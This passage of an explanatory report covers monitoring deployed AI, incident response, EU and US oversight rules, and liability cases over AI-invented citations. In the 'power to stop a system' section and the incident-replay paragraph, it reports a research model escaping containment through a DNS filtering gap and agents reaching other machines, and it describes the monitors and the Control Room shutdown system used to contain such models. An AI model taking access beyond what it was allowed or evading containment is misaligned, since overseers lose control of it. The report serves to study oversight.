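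Nobody had settled who should monitor the system. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The provider can change the model but may not see how a deployer uses it, while the deployer sees the use but can't inspect the model. Both miss some use, because employees ask AI services work questions through their personal accounts.

Staffing was another obstacle. Participants found it hard to hire qualified people or train their existing staff, and one warned that an organisation without enough experts could end up with blind spots and overconfidence. Human checking also has to grow with the number of users, and a system can spread to new offices faster than an employer can recruit people to check it.

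Incentives often discourage monitoring. Vendors have little reason to build monitoring tools unless customers will pay for them, and a company that reports an incident reveals information to competitors and litigants. Internal procedures can also delay monitoring. One participant complained that an organisation could take months to approve a study of how people use a system, even when the study was exempt from full ethics review.

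These are opinions from people who chose to attend, so they can't show how common each problem is or which monitoring methods work. They also date from mid-2025, before many offices had agents that worked alone for hours. Longer unattended runs probably make staffing and responsibility problems worse.

### From a trace to an alert

The leasing company should start by keeping a trace of every conversation, along with the version of the prompt and, if the provider discloses it, the version of the model. If failures jump on a Tuesday, staff can then check whether somebody changed the prompt on Monday. Participants in the NIST workshops noted that logs are often scattered across several systems. Logs also contain personal data, so the company has to decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

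Each week, an expert reads a random sample of conversations. Staff also read conversations flagged by a complaint, a reviewer's correction or a model grader. They find failures quickly this way, but only the random sample can show how common failures are.

The company then needs an alert threshold, the number of failures at which somebody must investigate. Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice. If the assistant normally fails in 2% of conversations and an expert reads 200 a week, four failures a week are typical.

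| Investigate at | False alarms if the rate is still 2% | Chance of an alert each week if the rate doubles to 4% | Average wait for that alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 failures | One week in 20 | 55% | About 2 weeks |
| 10 failures | One week in 130 | 28% | Between 3 and 4 weeks |

A lower threshold catches a decline sooner but wastes more staff time on chance variation. Reading more conversations reduces both the delay and the wasted time. For failures that do serious harm, such as sending one tenant another's bank details, the threshold should be a single case.

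### What a clean sample proves

A random sample with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, as with the 140 error-free briefs described earlier. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 random cases contain no failure is

(1 − p)^300

If the failure rate is 1%, a sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing no failures. Finding none therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

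If the assistant has 20,000 conversations a month, a failure rate just under 1% still means almost 200 failures. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every failure. A reader who recognises only a third of them, like the doctors who reviewed drafted replies, can rule out only rates above about 3%.

The 1% limit applies to the conversations as a whole. If 5% of users write in Spanish, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of their conversations, and 15 conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%. A company that wants the 1% limit for its Spanish-speaking users has to read 300 of their conversations.

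Finding one failure raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%, but it doesn't mean the system has got worse. A sample describes only the period it came from, so a model update the next morning can make the result obsolete.

### Why corrections and complaints mislead

Many organisations already record how often people edit or override a model's output. Kellogg and colleagues list edit and acceptance rates as measures of what users prefer. They are better measures of preference than of failure, because people edit for many reasons and also leave errors uncorrected.

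Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 drafted letters a month, of which 100 contain an error. They correct a third of these and reword another 150 because they dislike the tone, so they edit about 18% of the letters. The next model writes in a style they like but makes errors in 150 letters. They correct 50 of these and reword only 50 others, so the edit rate falls from 18% to 10% even though the error rate has risen from 10% to 15%.

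The edit rate also falls when reviewers are busier or trust the system more. And an override doesn't prove the system was wrong, since the dermatologists described earlier often rejected correct answers. To get an unbiased estimate, an organisation needs an expert to check a random sample of all drafts, including unedited ones, without seeing the reviewer's decision. It also helps if reviewers mark whether an edit corrected a fact or only the wording.

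Complaints have a different bias. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, which would make a system look worse than it is. But people can complain only about failures they notice. A prospective tenant who is wrongly told that no apartment is available will look elsewhere rather than complain. Complaints are most useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for.

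### From an alert to a repair

Suppose three tenants complain in one morning that the assistant promised to refund a non-refundable fee. The resulting alert should go to a named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays. If it goes to a shared inbox, everyone can assume someone else is dealing with it. One participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly.

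Larger organisations write incident response plans in advance. Under OpenAI's plan, automated monitoring, employees or users can raise an incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Response teams then assess its cause, scope and impact, and act to contain it. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September 2026 the company also introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally.

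At the leasing company, the named person should limit the damage before anybody knows the cause. They could roll back to last week's prompt or model, or restrict the assistant by sending every question about fees to staff. A restriction is usually better when only one topic has gone wrong, because tenants can still use the assistant to book tours. A rollback also requires the old version to be available, and if the company rents its model, the provider may have retired that version.

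Next, the company has to correct the harm. Staff need to search the logs for every conversation in which the assistant promised the refund and contact all of those tenants, because a new prompt won't help those who have already counted on the money. If one affected tenant in ten complains, the three complaints mean that about thirty tenants were affected. The law also requires companies to report some incidents.

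Once the damage is contained, the team can look for the cause. The model may have changed, or the property manager may have updated the fee schedule without updating the assistant's documents. Kellogg and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand who is accountable for the diagnosis, and confirming that the fault lies in the model rather than the software around it. A better prompt or a corrected database may be enough to fix the problem.

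The last step is to turn the incident into a test. OpenAI did this for agents used inside the company by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions, meaning actions its users would not have wanted, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model connected to its user's other machines and tried but failed to reach other employees' machines. Another company might rate that as more serious, so a replay is easier to interpret if somebody defines the severity levels before seeing the results.

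### Watching abilities instead of tools

A hospital may use one model in dozens of tools, each producing a few errors over time. In November 2025, Kellogg and colleagues proposed capability-based monitoring, in which the hospital groups those tools by the ability they share, such as summarising or translating, and monitors each ability across all the tools that use it. They list eight groups of abilities and nine things to measure, including factual accuracy and cost.

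Kellogg and colleagues note that a conventional hospital model, such as one that predicts sepsis, learns a single task from the records of a particular group of patients. It gets worse as the patients change, so it makes sense to monitor how well it does that task. A language model did not learn any one hospital task from any one group of patients. They therefore think that nobody can assume it will steadily decline, although its behavior may differ between populations in ways that are hard to predict.

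The other part is statistical. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from recorded visits and draft discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in all three. The reports are too rare to stand out in any one tool, but together they show that the model omits information when its input is very long. The hospital can then shorten the input for all three tools.

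Grouping results from several tools can reveal a problem that each team would miss on its own. Suppose three tools each normally leave something important out of 1% of their texts. One month, staff read 100 texts from each tool and find three omissions in each set. A tool that was working normally would produce three or more about 8% of the time, so none of the three teams would be alarmed. But if all three tools were working normally, nine or more omissions in the combined 300 texts would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

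Grouping tools can also hide a fault in one of them. If one tool had six omissions and the other two had one each, the faulty tool's team would have clear evidence of a problem. The total of eight would look less unusual, since normal tools would produce at least that many about 1% of the time. A hospital that groups its tools should therefore keep the separate counts too.

Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their lists of abilities and measures are incomplete, and many measures still need human reviewers. For routine screening, they propose the usual compromise of model graders backed by human checks. Very high-risk tools, such as one that recommends treatment without a doctor's involvement, would still need their own monitoring. A repair that works for discharge instructions may not work for visit notes, and a central team may respond more slowly to a single department's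 needs.

The framework was not tested in a hospital, so its benefits are still only predicted. A hospital could check them with little effort by regrouping a year of old error reports and seeing whether any shared fault would have been found sooner.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, some of Amazon's customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", a release of new or changed code.

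On 10 March Amazon's retail technology teams met to discuss recent outages. The Financial Times described the meeting from internal briefs and emails, and Amazon disputed parts of the newspaper's account in a response to Fortune. Rogelberg (2026) reported both versions in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting | A mandatory "deep dive" into several outages | A regular weekly review of operations |
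| The role of AI | A "trend of incidents" over several months, with AI-assisted changes among the factors | Only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and none involved AI-written code |
| Sign-off | Senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | No such requirement |

The accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The trend covered several months, while Amazon's answer covered the incidents discussed at one meeting. An engineer can also cause an AI-related incident without using AI-written code, for example by following a model's bad advice. The email about sign-off, which the Financial Times attributed to senior vice president Dave Treadwell, may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped or limited. These are only possible explanations, and Amazon offered none of them in the response Rogelberg reported.

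It is still unknown what AI did in the one incident Amazon acknowledged, or whether that incident was the outage customers noticed in early March. Neither account included the share of all changes that involved AI. If engineers used AI for half of their changes, AI would be involved in about half of the incidents even if it made no difference to the risk.

AI could also cause more outages without making any single change riskier. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Fortune that AI tools help programmers produce more code faster, which may disrupt the way companies write, check and release it. If one change in a thousand causes an outage, a company that makes twice as many changes will have twice as many outages unless it improves its checks.

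### Senior sign-off and staged release

Whatever Amazon decided, under the reported rule a senior engineer may recognise that a change will overload a database or delete records, and the junior engineer can learn from the explanation. But each approval takes a senior engineer's time and delays other changes, and automation bias can make the review less careful. A rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes also depends on engineers declaring that they used AI, and a busy engineer has a reason not to, because approval takes time.

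Staged release limits the damage from errors that nobody spotted. The company first gives the new version to perhaps 1% of customers, and software compares their rate of failed checkouts with everyone else's. If the new version does worse, the software rolls it back. Otherwise it goes to 10% of customers and eventually to all of them. This works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code.

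Suppose a faulty change would stop every customer from checking out. If sign-off by senior engineers catches a third of such changes, the expected damage falls to about 67% of the original. If staged release catches 90% of them while only 1% of customers have the new version, it falls to about 11% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%). Using both reduces it to about 7%. These rates are assumptions, but in this example staged release would still do better than sign-off if it caught only half of the faults.

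Monitoring after launch works less well for faults that take a long time to appear. Failed checkouts show up within minutes, but a change that slowly corrupts customers' records may reach everyone before anybody notices. A rollback restores the old code, but it can't unsend an email or retrieve a refund. Sign-off is most valuable for changes that could cause slow or irreversible damage like this. A company could therefore decide which changes need sign-off based on what they might damage and whether anyone could undo it, regardless of the engineer's rank or tools.

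A deployer can also release a new prompt or model in stages, but it usually has to wait longer to find out whether the change works. Software can count failed checkouts, while a person has to read a conversation to notice a false statement about a deposit. With the weekly sample of 200 described above, a doubling of the failure rate from 2% to 4% would take about two weeks to trigger an alert, so a first stage of one afternoon would catch only the most obvious faults.

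### The power to stop a system

A person who detects a failure also needs a way to stop the system, and the shutdown mechanism can itself fail. In September 2026, OpenAI was training an internal research model that was not supposed to have internet access. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch*, monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and about two and a half hours passed before an employee ended the run manually.

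OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In November it published an account of Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs across its research computers. *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to stop or pause a job and the end of the model's output.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI monitors models in training and stops jobs. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on how serious a problem looks, they either raise an alert or pause the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take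 up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, and OpenAI is working to remove this delay.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it works again. It covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. Products for customers have separate procedures for taking a model offline.

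OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents monitoring and blocking as parts of a wider set of safeguards. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) explains that the halt does not depend on each research team building its own off switch. OpenAI also conceded that it can't guarantee its barriers will always hold against more capable models, and it uses its strongest models to search for weaknesses.

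The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem or to decide. In September, a working Control Room could have saved most of the two and a half hours, but not the time before the alert. Likewise, in an ordinary office, a fast off switch for a faulty assistant makes little difference if the only manager allowed to use it is on a flight. An organisation can avoid this by letting anyone on duty stop the system and requiring a manager's approval only to restart it.

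Failing closed suits a research laboratory, where an unnecessary halt mostly wastes time and computing power. In a hospital, patients may depend on the tool's work, so staff must be able to take over as soon as it stops. Kellogg and colleagues warn that employees who rely on language models can lose the skills to work without them, which makes it hard to take a failing tool offline. They recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI. A hospital could combine this practice with a test of the off switch by stopping a tool on a quiet day and having staff do its work for an hour.

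## Who answers for an error in law, contract and professional duty

A few laws require human oversight of particular AI systems, but most language models used in offices fall outside them. Who pays when an error does harm therefore depends on older rules about contracts, careless statements and professional duties, which apply whether a person or a model wrote the text.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

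The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its most detailed oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are standalone systems, such as AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). Others are part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

Most office uses of language models are not high-risk under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A company can have a model summarise supplier contracts or answer questions about parking without triggering the high-risk rules, but they apply if it uses the same model to rank job applicants. The Act also exempts some uses in sensitive areas such as hiring if the system only performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't profile anyone. A tool that converts applications to a standard format might be exempt, but one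 that scores the applicants would not.

Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to build in the means for this, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

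- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. They must also tell people when such a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

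None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 stays exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

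Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act describe what overseers must have but don't specify how well they must perform. They set no minimum review time and no share of errors that people have to catch. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the law relies on oversight without any evidence that it works. That objection goes too far, since some reviewers do catch most errors. But awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because a doctor can know all about the bias and still miss errors.

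The standards set by the words "effectively", "authority" and "support" are harder to meet. An employer that gives one person four hundred applicant rankings to approve in a day would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support. Results from tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. If each person catches a third of the wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, the two together catch 56% (1 − (2/3)²). If one follows the other's verdict, they catch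 only a third.

### When a reviewed text needs no label

Article 50 of the AI Act affects more offices because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, despite the delay to the rules for high-risk systems.

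Suppose a city uses a model to write a web page about contaminated tap water. The page needs a label unless an official checks it against the laboratory results and the city takes editorial responsibility for it. The labelling duty doesn't cover internal summaries or letters to individual customers, because nobody publishes them to inform the public.

Article 50 doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. An official who corrects only the punctuation and misses wrong safety advice has still reviewed the page in some sense. Editorial responsibility partly makes up for this, because the city can't blame the model for the advice. But the exception gives publishers a reason to call a quick skim a review, because they can then leave off the label. A record of which facts the official checked, and against what, would help distinguish a skim from a careful review.

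### Decisions that no person has really made

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Companies may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

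A bank can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve" on every automated refusal. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a model that recommends which tenants to accept, if leasing staff almost always follow its recommendations.

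This test of human involvement may also be useful outside data protection. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning oversight under the AI Act can draw on the GDPR. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, treating a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement.

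In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when companies may automate decisions. The existing wording applies unless the EU adopts that proposal, which is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026. According to Orrick, the amendments' main change to data protection concerns the use of sensitive data to detect bias.

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 on their use of AI. Its strictest requirements cover high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, after which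 they must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The memorandum counts a system as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency that uses a model to recommend benefit cuts can't escape the requirements by having a caseworker approve each one. Article 22, by contrast, doesn't apply when a person is involved enough in the decision, which gives companies a reason to overstate how much their staff do. The memorandum still lets agencies judge what oversight is suitable, and a lenient agency could accept a caseworker who approves everything.

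### Court filings with invented citations

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) applied this rule in a patent case, *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.*

Lexos's lawyers had to answer a request to exclude their technical expert, who had worked from an incomplete definition of a key term. The lawyer who drafted the answer asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, and at one point told it to act as a judge and write an order in Lexos's favour. The court listed eleven problems in the resulting brief, which cited a case that didn't exist, quoted sentences that no court had written and misdescribed real decisions. One of those decisions was the opposite of what Lexos needed, because it had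 upheld the exclusion of expert evidence that relied on a wrong definition.

Five lawyers signed the brief, and none of them checked the citations. In February 2026 the court found that all five had broken the rule and fined four of them a total of $12,000.

| Lawyer | Part in the brief | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter, with 30 years' experience | Used ChatGPT and didn't tell the others | $5,000, and removal from the case |
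| Lead lawyer, who also managed a law firm | Signed without reading | $3,000 |
| Senior lawyer at the same firm | Signed without reading, and was on holiday when it was filed | $3,000 |
| Local lawyer, who filed it | Read it on the day it was due but didn't check the citations | $1,000 |
| Junior lawyer | Made small edits, and had no instructions to review the substance | None |

Any of the five could have looked up each case in a legal database and read the cited passage. Overstock's lawyers did so and gave the court a table of the errors. The court held that nobody who signs can delegate this duty, so trusting an experienced colleague or not knowing that he had used ChatGPT was no excuse. Lexos suffered too, because the court struck out the faulty citations and refused to let its lawyers add new ones, which left the brief with three cases to rely on.

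The lead lawyer's firm had banned AI, so its lawyers argued that they had no reason to suspect a problem. The court said that a ban without training, enforcement or verification was not enough, particularly when the firm worked with outside lawyers whom the ban didn't cover. It ordered the drafter and the lead lawyer to file written procedures to ensure that future citations were accurate.

Courts differ on how much of the blame belongs to the firm. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), Delaware's Court of Chancery noted in an order that a firm must share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless circumstances are exceptional. The lawyer who signed the brief had used an AI tool and left the citation check to others. The judge, Lori Will, wrote that counsel could not fulfill the duty by relying on a paralegal, let alone a computer program.

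According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. After being told that the brief contained invented quotations, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the wrong descriptions of the cases in place. In November 2026, Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. She spared the firm because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed its training.

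Other courts have divided the cost differently. Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026) reports that a New York appeals court made the lawyer pay $8,000 and the firm $2,500. In a federal case in Delaware, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge fined two lawyers but not the local one, who had received the filing at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. The local lawyer in Kansas had also received the brief on the day it was due and accepted responsibility, but had to pay.

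A second review doesn't always catch errors. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for invented citations. Opposing lawyers had found the errors. PYMNTS adds that the firm had policies and training on AI, but its staff had not followed them, and an internal second review had missed the errors.

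### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It grew by about five cases a day between those dates, although some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found.

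Vaquill counted 885 American cases in which the party had no lawyer and 587 that involved one. Only 116 of those 587 are marked as having led to a professional sanction, since the database also includes warnings. Among entries that give a sum of money, the median is $3,000. The database can't be used to calculate how often lawyers who use AI file false citations, because nobody knows how many filings they prepare with it or how many errors went unnoticed.

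Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, so banning ChatGPT would not solve the problem. The safer rule is to check every citation against the original decision, whatever tool found it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions that one US state has amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

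Honesty after an error also affects the penalty. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. This gives firms a reason to prepare a response to errors, as deployers do for incidents.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can also owe money for what its chatbot tells a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the airline issuing the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and then applied, but the airline refused because its policy ruled out claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page stating this policy.

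In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had denied liability for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong.

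The airline's staff could not have read every reply before a customer saw it, but before launch they could have asked the chatbot a few dozen questions about refunds and compared its answers with the policy. They could then have repeated the test whenever the policy or the chatbot changed.

The Air Canada ruling is a small-claims decision and doesn't bind other courts, so *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026) overstates its effect in treating it as the end of the excuse that "the AI did it". The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT and Air Canada gave the tribunal no details of how it worked. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, because a company usually can't escape responsibility for a wrong price by blaming the website where it posted it.

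### Deloitte's partial refund

When a consultant delivers a faulty report, the contract largely determines who pays. The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review its system for penalising jobseekers on welfare who miss their obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

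In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, so the government still paid for most of the work. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed, which may be true, but readers can't check findings against sources that don't exist.

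Deloitte's authors should have opened every source they cited, and whoever approved the report should have confirmed that they had. The department could also have checked a sample before publishing. If a tenth of a report's references are false, a client who opens 20 at random has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one of them. Checking 20 references would take an hour or two, much less time than correcting a published report.

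### What a contract can shift

The company behind the model did not pay in any of these cases. Providers usually make their customers responsible for checking the output. OpenAI, for example, tells users in its terms of use to evaluate the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

A large deployer may be able to negotiate better terms. The leasing company could ask its provider for notice before a model changes, access to full traces, and compensation if the assistant reveals one tenant's details to another. They could also agree on a measurable standard, such as booking 98% of tours for the right date in a monthly random sample, and on who labels the sample. A promise of "human oversight" would be much harder to enforce, because the parties could disagree about what it meant.

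Such terms only divide the cost between the companies. A tenant who lost money because of a false answer would still normally claim against the landlord or the leasing company, and wouldn't need to know which model produced the answer.

### Whether liability leads to better checking

These cases can be read as evidence that liability makes organisations check, because each error they miss then does them more harm. After the Kansas court demanded an explanation, the local lawyer's firm adopted a rule that authors must independently verify anything they produce with generative AI. The lawyer's personal fine was only $1,000, but the public criticism probably mattered more to someone who had practised in that court for 25 years.

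This incentive is weak when few of the people harmed bring a claim. Suppose a chatbot's wrong answer costs each customer C$650, and one customer in a hundred takes the airline to a tribunal and wins C$812. The airline then expects to pay about C$8 per wrong answer, so it saves money by skipping any test that costs more than C$8 per error prevented. Courts are unusual because the opposing side has the skill and a strong reason to check every citation. Deloitte's report had no opponent checking it, and its errors were discovered because an academic happened to recognise them.

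The count of court cases doesn't show whether penalties work. Vaquill found 207 American entries involving lawyers in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October, after three years of widely publicised fines. But lawyers were also using AI more, and courts and opponents were looking harder for errors, so the share of filings with invented citations may have risen or fallen.

The other reading is that liability puts the blame on the last person to touch the output. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator with limited control over it can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the organisation behind it. One example in the paper is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.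 Investigators partly blamed the operators, who had been misled by a control panel light. The light showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, not that the valve had closed.

The Air Canada, Deloitte and Kansas cases are not examples of a powerless operator taking the blame for a machine. In the first two, the organisation paid. In the Kansas case, the court fined the senior lawyers who had signed the brief without reading it, although they had the authority to reject it and the means to check it. The court spared the junior lawyer, who it found was in an "untenable position".

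The Delaware case is closer, since the lawyer paid and the firm didn't. The lawyer was senior and could have looked up the cases, so the fine seems fair. The reason for sparing the firm is more troubling. In the order, Will asked the firm about its policies, training and safeguards, but not about how much time its staff had to check citations. If a policy and a training course are enough protection, employers have little reason to pay for the hours that careful checking takes.

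A reviewer is more likely to become a crumple zone, blamed for failures they could do little to prevent, when they have little time and little power, like a caseworker who must approve 300 benefit decisions a day. If the agency dismisses the caseworker after a scandal, the next one will face the same queue. Fining the agency would give it a reason to hire more caseworkers, replace the model or automate less, none of which the caseworker could do.

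Reviewers should still sometimes answer for their mistakes. A caseworker who had an hour for each decision and spent it on the phone is at fault in a way that a caseworker with 300 cases isn't. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know how long the person had, what evidence they could see and what happened when they rejected an output. Organisations rarely have a reason to record this, because the records may show that the organisation was at fault. From December 2027, Article 26 of the EU AI Act will make such records more useful for high-risk systems, because it requires the deployer, not the individual reviewer, to ensure that the people overseeing a system have the necessary competence, authority and support.

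## The jobs and teams that do the checking

A deployer that wants competent overseers has to hire or train them and decide what each one may do. Surveys of privacy and AI governance staff suggest that organisations mostly add this work to existing jobs, so a count of job titles would miss much of it.

### What managers expected in 2024

In a 2024 MIT Sloan Management Review article, Cappelli and colleagues expected some companies to employ a data librarian to catalogue and curate the documents a model draws on. Many of the leasing assistant's failures happened because this work was not done well. For example, nobody had given it the information that the Texas property had no virtual tours.

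Cappelli and colleagues also proposed a central office that would produce all of a company's important model output, at least at first. The office could test whether an answer holds up when someone slightly changes the data or the wording of the prompt. If it asked in twenty ways whether to open an office in Spain and twelve answers were in favour, managers would learn that the answer depends on the wording. The sales and finance departments could not learn this from one report each. The researchers thought that with such an office, deciding between conflicting outputs would become more of a compliance task than a technical one, and the legal department could take it on.

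A central office is harder to maintain now that more than half of US employees use AI at work at least occasionally. Staff can get an answer in a minute, so they have little reason to wait for another department. A central office still makes sense for a few documents, such as reports to the board, where two conflicting versions would cause serious problems.

The expectation about lawyers was closer to what happened. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) from IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. The functions it lists include privacy, legal, security and internal audit. In a common example from the report, an organisation adds questions about AI to the forms it already uses to assess privacy risks. These staff decide which uses of AI to allow, but they don't usually settle which of two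 reports about Spain to believe. The manager who receives both reports still has to do that.

Few of these people work only on AI. IAPP, a privacy association, surveyed its own community in spring 2025 and received more than 1,600 responses (*Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*). Captain Compliance, a company that sells compliance software, reports in its summary, *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, that 36% of respondents had AI responsibilities and that 98% of those also worked on privacy. The overlap is probably smaller elsewhere, because a privacy association mostly reaches people who work on privacy.

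Their teams may also be shrinking. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals by ISACA, an association for people who work in technology governance, the median privacy team had five members, down from eight a year earlier. If the workload stayed the same, each remaining person would have 60% more to do, even without new AI duties. In the same survey, 65% considered their role more stressful than five years ago. However, the respondents may have come from smaller organisations than the year before, and AI is only one of several pressures on privacy teams.

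### Who decides what

The table describes eight roles as organisations typically arrange them. In a small company, one person may hold several.

| Role | Decision | Evidence | Authority | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who reviews their own drafts | Whether a draft is good enough to send | The draft, and the sources if they open them | Can change or discard it | Errors in subjects they don't know |
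| Senior colleague who signs off | Whether the work may go out | The finished draft, often without the sources | Can block it | Omissions |
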